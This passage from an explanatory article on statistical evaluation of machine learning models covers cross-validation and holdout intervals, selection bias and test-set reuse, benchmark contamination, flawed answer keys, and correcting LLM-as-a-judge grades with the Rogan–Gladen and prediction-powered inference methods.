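- **Nested cross-validation** was accurate on small datasets. It did worse on tuned neural networks, but the researchers could afford only three repetitions there, and nearly all the standard errors had hit one of the built-in limits.
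- **The naive interval** was consistently narrow, with coverage a little too low. It did worst with decision trees, especially when each fold was a single example.
- **A single 90/10 split** had coverage about 4 points too low on average, and noticeably wider intervals than the naive method or the Nadeau–Bengio correction.

The trouble with decision trees fits the theory, because removing one example can change a tree's whole structure. As samples grew, the naive interval also maintained its coverage of Bayle and colleagues' target, but its coverage of the final model's error fell for algorithms that were still improving with more data. The models in cross-validation train on less data than the final model, and as the interval narrows, even a small difference in error is enough to put the final model's error outside it.

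These are the recommended methods, with the minimum settings and the number of model fits they need:

| Examples | Method | Settings | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Nested cross-validation | 5 folds, 25 repetitions | 375 |
| Up to 100 | Conservative Z | 25 divisions into halves, 10 splits each | 510 |
| More than 100 | Nadeau–Bengio correction | 25 splits, 90/10 | 25 |
| More than 100 | Conservative Z | 10 divisions into halves, 5 splits each | 105 |

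The best method that needs little computation relies on a guess, and nobody has proved its coverage, even for large samples. But it worked well across many kinds of data, and 25 fits are practical for most models of this size, so it is a sensible default for more than 100 examples.

The choice of target also seemed to matter less in the benchmark than the least-squares theorem suggests. Every method's intervals covered the fitted model's error about as often as the procedure's average error. Whether an estimate was closer to one or the other depended more on the algorithm and the data than on the method. The study used only independent examples, tested only binary classification and regression, and did little tuning, so its recommendations may not carry over to image or language models.

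### What a holdout costs

The ordinary confidence interval from a separate (holdout) test set requires only one model fit and no assumption about stability. It is valid for the model that the developers tested.

When the developers hold out 200 of their 1,000 emails, the filter trains on less data and the interval is more than twice as wide as the naive one. If they then retrain on all 1,000 emails, the interval applies to the old filter, not the one they will use. Bates and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice. A very small test set is a more serious problem. In the crime data, the single split left only ten communities for testing, and the 90% intervals missed the true value 34% of the time.

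Both drawbacks shrink as data become plentiful. With 100,000 labelled emails, the developers could hold out 10,000, still train on 90,000, and measure 87% accuracy with a standard error of 0.34 points. The naive interval from ten-fold cross-validation would be about a third as wide, but it is harder to justify and takes at least ten times as much training. With 100 emails, they would learn very little from a holdout of 20, and it is reasonable to fit a small model several hundred times to get a better answer.

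## What errors does the interval leave out?

The interval from a separate test set accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases. That error shrinks as the test set grows, but most other errors don't. Suppose something inflates the spam filter's measured accuracy by one percentage point. With 1,000 test emails, the standard error is 1.06 points, and the 95% interval contains true performance in about 84% of samples. With 10,000 emails it does so in only 16%, and with 100,000 practically never, because the extra data narrow the interval around the inflated value.

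### Picking the winner

Suppose the developers have twenty filters, each with a true accuracy of 87%, and the filters make independent errors on the 1,000 test emails. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring filter will therefore score about 89% on average, 2.0 points above its true accuracy.

A Wilson interval for one filter chosen in advance lies entirely above the true accuracy about 2.5% of the time. The interval for the highest-scoring of the twenty filters lies too high whenever any of the twenty intervals does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

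The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 2.7 points for 100 filters and 3.4 for 1,000. It is smaller if the filters tend to misclassify the same emails. With a correlation of 0.67 between their scores, as for filters A and B, the best of twenty would be about 1.1 points too high. Unlike the other errors in this section, selection bias also shrinks with more data. With 100,000 emails and independent errors, the best of twenty would be 0.2 points too high.

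An analyst can allow for selection with the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For k models, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin that holds for all of them at once:

t = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

With 1,000 emails, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for twenty and 9.4 for a million. Developers can therefore use one test set for a great many models if they choose all the models before seeing any results.

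Developers usually look at an email filter's score, change the filter and test again, so the later filters depend on the test emails. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that the usual corrections for multiple testing don't cover such choices.

As an extreme case, suppose a developer submits about 100 "filters" that label every email by coin flip. Each scores about 50% on the 1,000 test emails. The developer reverses the labels of every filter that scored below 50%, then combines all of them by majority vote. The combined filter will score about 60% on the test emails, although it is still no better than a coin flip on new ones. Picking the best of the 100 instead would have given a score of about 54%.

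Dwork and colleagues show that the damage depends on how much the developers learn from the test set. With k bits of feedback there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and the union bound has to cover the final model that each one could lead to. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 histories, so Hoeffding's margin is 7.3 points. Ten exact scores out of 1,000 allow about 10³⁰, which widens the margin to 19 points. These are worst cases, but they explain why competition organisers often limit how many scores entrants can see.

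### Fresh data, or less feedback

The simplest remedy is to choose the winning filter on one set of emails and measure it on another. Its score on 1,000 fresh emails is unbiased, no matter how many filters the developers compared, and the ordinary interval is valid again. If they dislike the result and go back to tuning, they need another fresh set.

Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout" for when fresh data are too expensive. Developers can use the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each filter's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold that determines whether the scores count as close.

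The number of queries that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the developers don't overfit too often. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related method, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, that keeps competition leaderboards accurate. Both methods need an organiser who controls access to the answers, so they can't protect a benchmark whose answers anyone can download.

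Stopping as soon as a result looks good is also a form of selection. Suppose the developers compare two equally good filters after every 100 emails, up to 1,000, and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. They will declare a winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%. To keep the rate at about 5%, they could fix the number of emails in advance and test once, or stop early only if the p-value is below about 0.011 and use that same threshold for the final test.

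The betting intervals described earlier solve the problem more neatly. If the odds are fair, the chance of reaching $20 at any point, even if the gambler later loses the money, is at most 1 in 20. The developers can therefore check a betting interval after every email and stop whenever they like.

### New images for an old benchmark

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for most of a decade, so they are a good place to look for harm from reusing a test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two of the most popular test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

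Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model had scored 82.9%, with a 95% interval of 82.5% to 83.2%. On the new images it scored 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, from tuning models on the old test set
- a distribution gap, from differences between the old and new populations
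- ordinary sampling error in the new test set

Sampling error can't explain much of the drop, because the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images and a margin of at most about one point. To separate the other two explanations, the researchers compared the drop across models. The newest models lost the least, although they should have lost the most if tuning on the test set were to blame, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

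The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores.

This is strong evidence that reuse did little harm to those two benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about a benchmark with 200 questions, where chance differences between models are several times larger and tuning can exploit them. The risk is also greater when developers see many results and publish one. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A ranking can avoid this bias by counting only votes cast after a developer has chosen which variant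 to release.

### Questions the model has already seen

Language models train on huge collections of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Let c be the share of test questions that the model saw in training, a its accuracy on new questions and b its accuracy on the ones it saw. The expected score is (1 − c)a + cb, so it is too high by

c × (b − a)

If a model would get 80% of new questions right but has memorized the answers to a tenth of the test, it will score 82%. Adding more questions from the same source doesn't help, because the model may have seen a tenth of those too.

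The remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private to reduce the risk. It notes that training on a benchmark's format, not just its contents, can raise a score.

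A comparison between old and new questions has its own sampling error. With 1,000 of each and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error for the difference is 3.5 points, so the comparison would usually fail to detect the two-point bias in the example. The new questions must also be as hard as the old ones, which Recht and colleagues found very difficult to achieve even for photographs.

### Cases unlike the test

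The interval also leaves out any error caused by differences between the test population and the cases the model handles in use. The spam filter correctly classifies 70% of spam and 98.3% of genuine email. If spam rose from 40% of all email to 60%, the filter's accuracy would fall from 87% to 81.3%, below the original interval of 84.9% to 89.1%.

The developers can correct for this change without another test by weighting the two accuracies by the new shares. The standard error becomes 1.4 points. But reweighting assumes that the filter is as accurate as before within each group. If the spammers have also changed how they write, the developers will have to label some of the new spam to measure the filter's accuracy on it. That is why the International Network asks evaluators to match the prompts, interactions and difficulty of real use as far as is practical.

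### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some benchmark questions have a wrong reference answer. If a share e of the answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e. For a model with true accuracy θ, suppose that its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key, and let m be the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong reference answer. The expected score is

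θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ) × e × m

If each question has four options and 5% of the answer key is wrong, m is about one third. A model with 95% true accuracy then scores 90.3%, and one with 90% scores 85.7%. The errors in the key lower each score by more than four points and slightly narrow the gap between the models.

Mistakes in the answer key are harmless if they are unrelated to the model's mistakes. But if a model was trained on the same faulty sources that the key's writers used, it will repeat their errors and be marked correct. It could then score higher than a model that gives the right answers.

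OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its reviewers examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems they examined. Some tests rejected working solutions for lacking details that the description never asked for.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions failed all of them, the highest score an agent could earn without help from memory would be about 84%. Agents may have had such help, since OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or other details of the problems. The top two leaderboard entries discussed earlier scored 79.2%, and the ordinary margin of 3.6 points for that score doesn't account for flawed tests or memorized fixes.

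The audit covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so it can't show how often tests accept bad solutions. Similarly, correcting an answer key only where models failed can raise their scores but never lower them. Evaluators who want to know the error rate of a whole key should check a random sample of its answers.

### Correcting an automatic grader

Many tests have no fixed answer key. A person could judge whether a summary is accurate or an answer is helpful, but that is slow, so evaluators often have a language model grade the answers. This is like using a key with many errors, and the error rate usually differs between right and wrong answers.

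Two numbers describe such a grader. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly correct answers that it marks correct. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. If the tested model's true accuracy is θ, the expected share of answers that the grader marks correct is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

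θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 marks 80% of answers as correct. The corrected accuracy is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1), or 81.25%.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With this grader, they cancel exactly at a true accuracy of 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 55%, and one with 95% would score 91%. Measured differences between models are a fifth smaller than the true differences.

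The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so it also divides the standard error by J. With a J of 0.80, the standard error grows by a quarter even if the developers know q₀ and q₁ exactly. For 1,000 graded answers, it rises from 1.3 points to 1.6.

In practice, they have to estimate both rates from answers that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the delta method to include this uncertainty. If people grade m₁ correct answers and m₀ incorrect ones,

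Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

With 100 human-graded answers of each kind, the standard error in the example is 2.8 points. A plain random sample of 200 answers, graded only by people, would have the same standard error, so the 1,000 machine grades do not make the estimate more precise. Even unlimited machine grading would reduce the standard error only to 2.4 points.

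Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the same number of human grades directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited machine grades. None of the seven graders they tried on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although one did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

The correction is still worth making, because the uncorrected interval is much worse. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the uncorrected interval's coverage was close to zero at most true accuracies, while the corrected interval's coverage was close to 95% at all of them.

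### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the grader's error rates and then divides by J. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) corrects more directly, by estimating the grader's average error and subtracting it.

Suppose the grader scores a large set of N answers, and both the grader and a person score a separate random sample of n. Write f for the grader's score on an answer and Y for the person's. The estimate is

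θ̂ = (mean of f over the N answers) − (mean of f − Y over the n answers)

The first mean is on average E[f], and the second is on average E[f] − E[Y]. Subtracting leaves E[Y], the true accuracy, however bad the grader is. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n

Machine grades are easy to collect, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term is small if the grader usually agrees with the person, because f − Y is then usually zero.

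A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's scores by a number λ, which controls how much the estimate relies on them:

θ̂ = (mean of Y over n) + λ × (mean of f over N − mean of f over n)

If λ is 0, this is the ordinary average of the human grades, and if λ is 1, it is the original method. The variance is lowest when

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)]

The table uses the same grader, with 200 randomly chosen human grades and 10,000 machine grades. The true accuracy is 81.25%.

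| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades, uncorrected | 80.0% | 0.4 points |
| Human grades only | 81.25% | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 81.25% | 2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 81.25% | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | about 81.25% | 1.8 points |

The uncorrected interval, typically 79.2% to 80.8%, is by far the narrowest, but it usually misses the true accuracy. With PPI++, the 200 human grades give an estimate about as precise as 500 human grades would give on their own.

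When N is much larger than n, PPI++ reduces the number of human grades needed by a fraction of about ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's scores and the person's. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule: predictions that explain half the variation in the outcome roughly halve the number of labels needed. The paper's formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 human labels.

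A poor grader can make the original method worse than using no grader. Suppose half the answers are correct and the grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. The variance of f − Y is then 0.40 and that of Y is 0.25, so the original method needs at least 60% more human grades than using no grader. PPI++ would choose a small λ and need about 4% fewer than using no grader. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that adding more predictions can worsen the results in small samples even when some of the predictions are good.

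### Which correction?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. For right-or-wrong scores, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible in this setting.

They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Across 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% interval's coverage fell as low as 0%. PPI++ had close to 90% coverage, and its intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless for estimating a win rate.

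But 10% of the votes was only 40 to 50 labels per pair of models, and the ordinary 90% interval for that many labels is about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak (J between 0.14 and 0.46) that the machine grades don't seem to have narrowed the intervals.

Lee and colleagues also prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when the human-graded answers differ in accuracy from the tested ones, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the human-graded answers came from a model with 50% accuracy. The grader in the example overrates that model by 5 points, so the original prediction-powered method would subtract 5 points from 80% and give 75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 81.25%.

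The grader's error rates may not stay the same, however. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the grader, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
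| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human grades | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The grader was much better at judging Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09). If the analyst assumes the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the correction divides the difference between their raw scores by J. If the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, the correction therefore widens that model's lead and makes it look even more certain.

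PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead, but its interval also excluded the true lead. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no estimate can be trusted much when the grader is this poor. On mathematics questions, where the grader was better, the PPI++ interval contained the true lead of 0.3 points, while the uncorrected interval and the one with shared error rates both excluded it.

The best design is therefore to have people grade a random sample of each tested model's own answers, and to use PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when the human grades come from elsewhere, but only with evidence that the grader's error rates apply to the tested model's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for every model, with intervals, as well as the difference in J between models.

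When comparing two models, people should grade both models' answers to the same questions. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on six sets of machine translations and found that using different inputs for the two systems raised the average variance of prediction-powered estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. In one comparison, intervals from an automatic metric alone contained the true value about 30% of the time instead of 95%. Prediction-powered intervals with the same metric stayed close to 95% and were narrower than those from human grades alone.

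The saving in such a comparison depends on how well the metric predicts the difference between two systems' human scores on the same input, rather than each score on its own. Even a metric that is negatively correlated with human scores can help, because λ can be negative. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the usual normal test gave too many false positives when there were few human grades. A permutation test was more reliable in those simulations, but it assumes symmetry.

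### When the grader is no better than the model

Evaluators most want help from automatic graders when a new model may be better than all earlier ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that automatic graders offer limited savings in this case.

They first show how badly uncorrected grades can mislead. Suppose a grader answers a set of yes-or-no questions, gets 80% right, and marks other models by whether they agree with its answers. One model gets the same 80% right and half of the rest. It scores 90%, because it agrees with the grader on the 80% they both get right and the 10% they both get wrong. A perfect model scores only 80%, since it disagrees with the grader on every question the grader gets wrong.

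Correction removes this bias, but it can't make a weak grader informative. With right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can get more precision from n human grades plus machine grades than n/(1 − ρ²) human grades would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between machine and human grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model answers correctly. In that case, machine grades can at best halve the number of human grades needed.

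The grader in the 81.25% example does better than this because it marks 93% of answers correctly, well above the tested model's accuracy. On MMLU and the conversational tasks in MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that right-or-wrong machine grades more than doubled the value of human grades only when leading models judged a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The gain was often well below a factor of two. Letting the grader express its uncertainty as a probability helped a little.

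The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A grader that can run a program, or compare a calculation with a known result, may be far more accurate than the model it grades. On tasks without such a check, human grades remain the main expense, and a tenfold increase in machine grades will barely narrow the interval.
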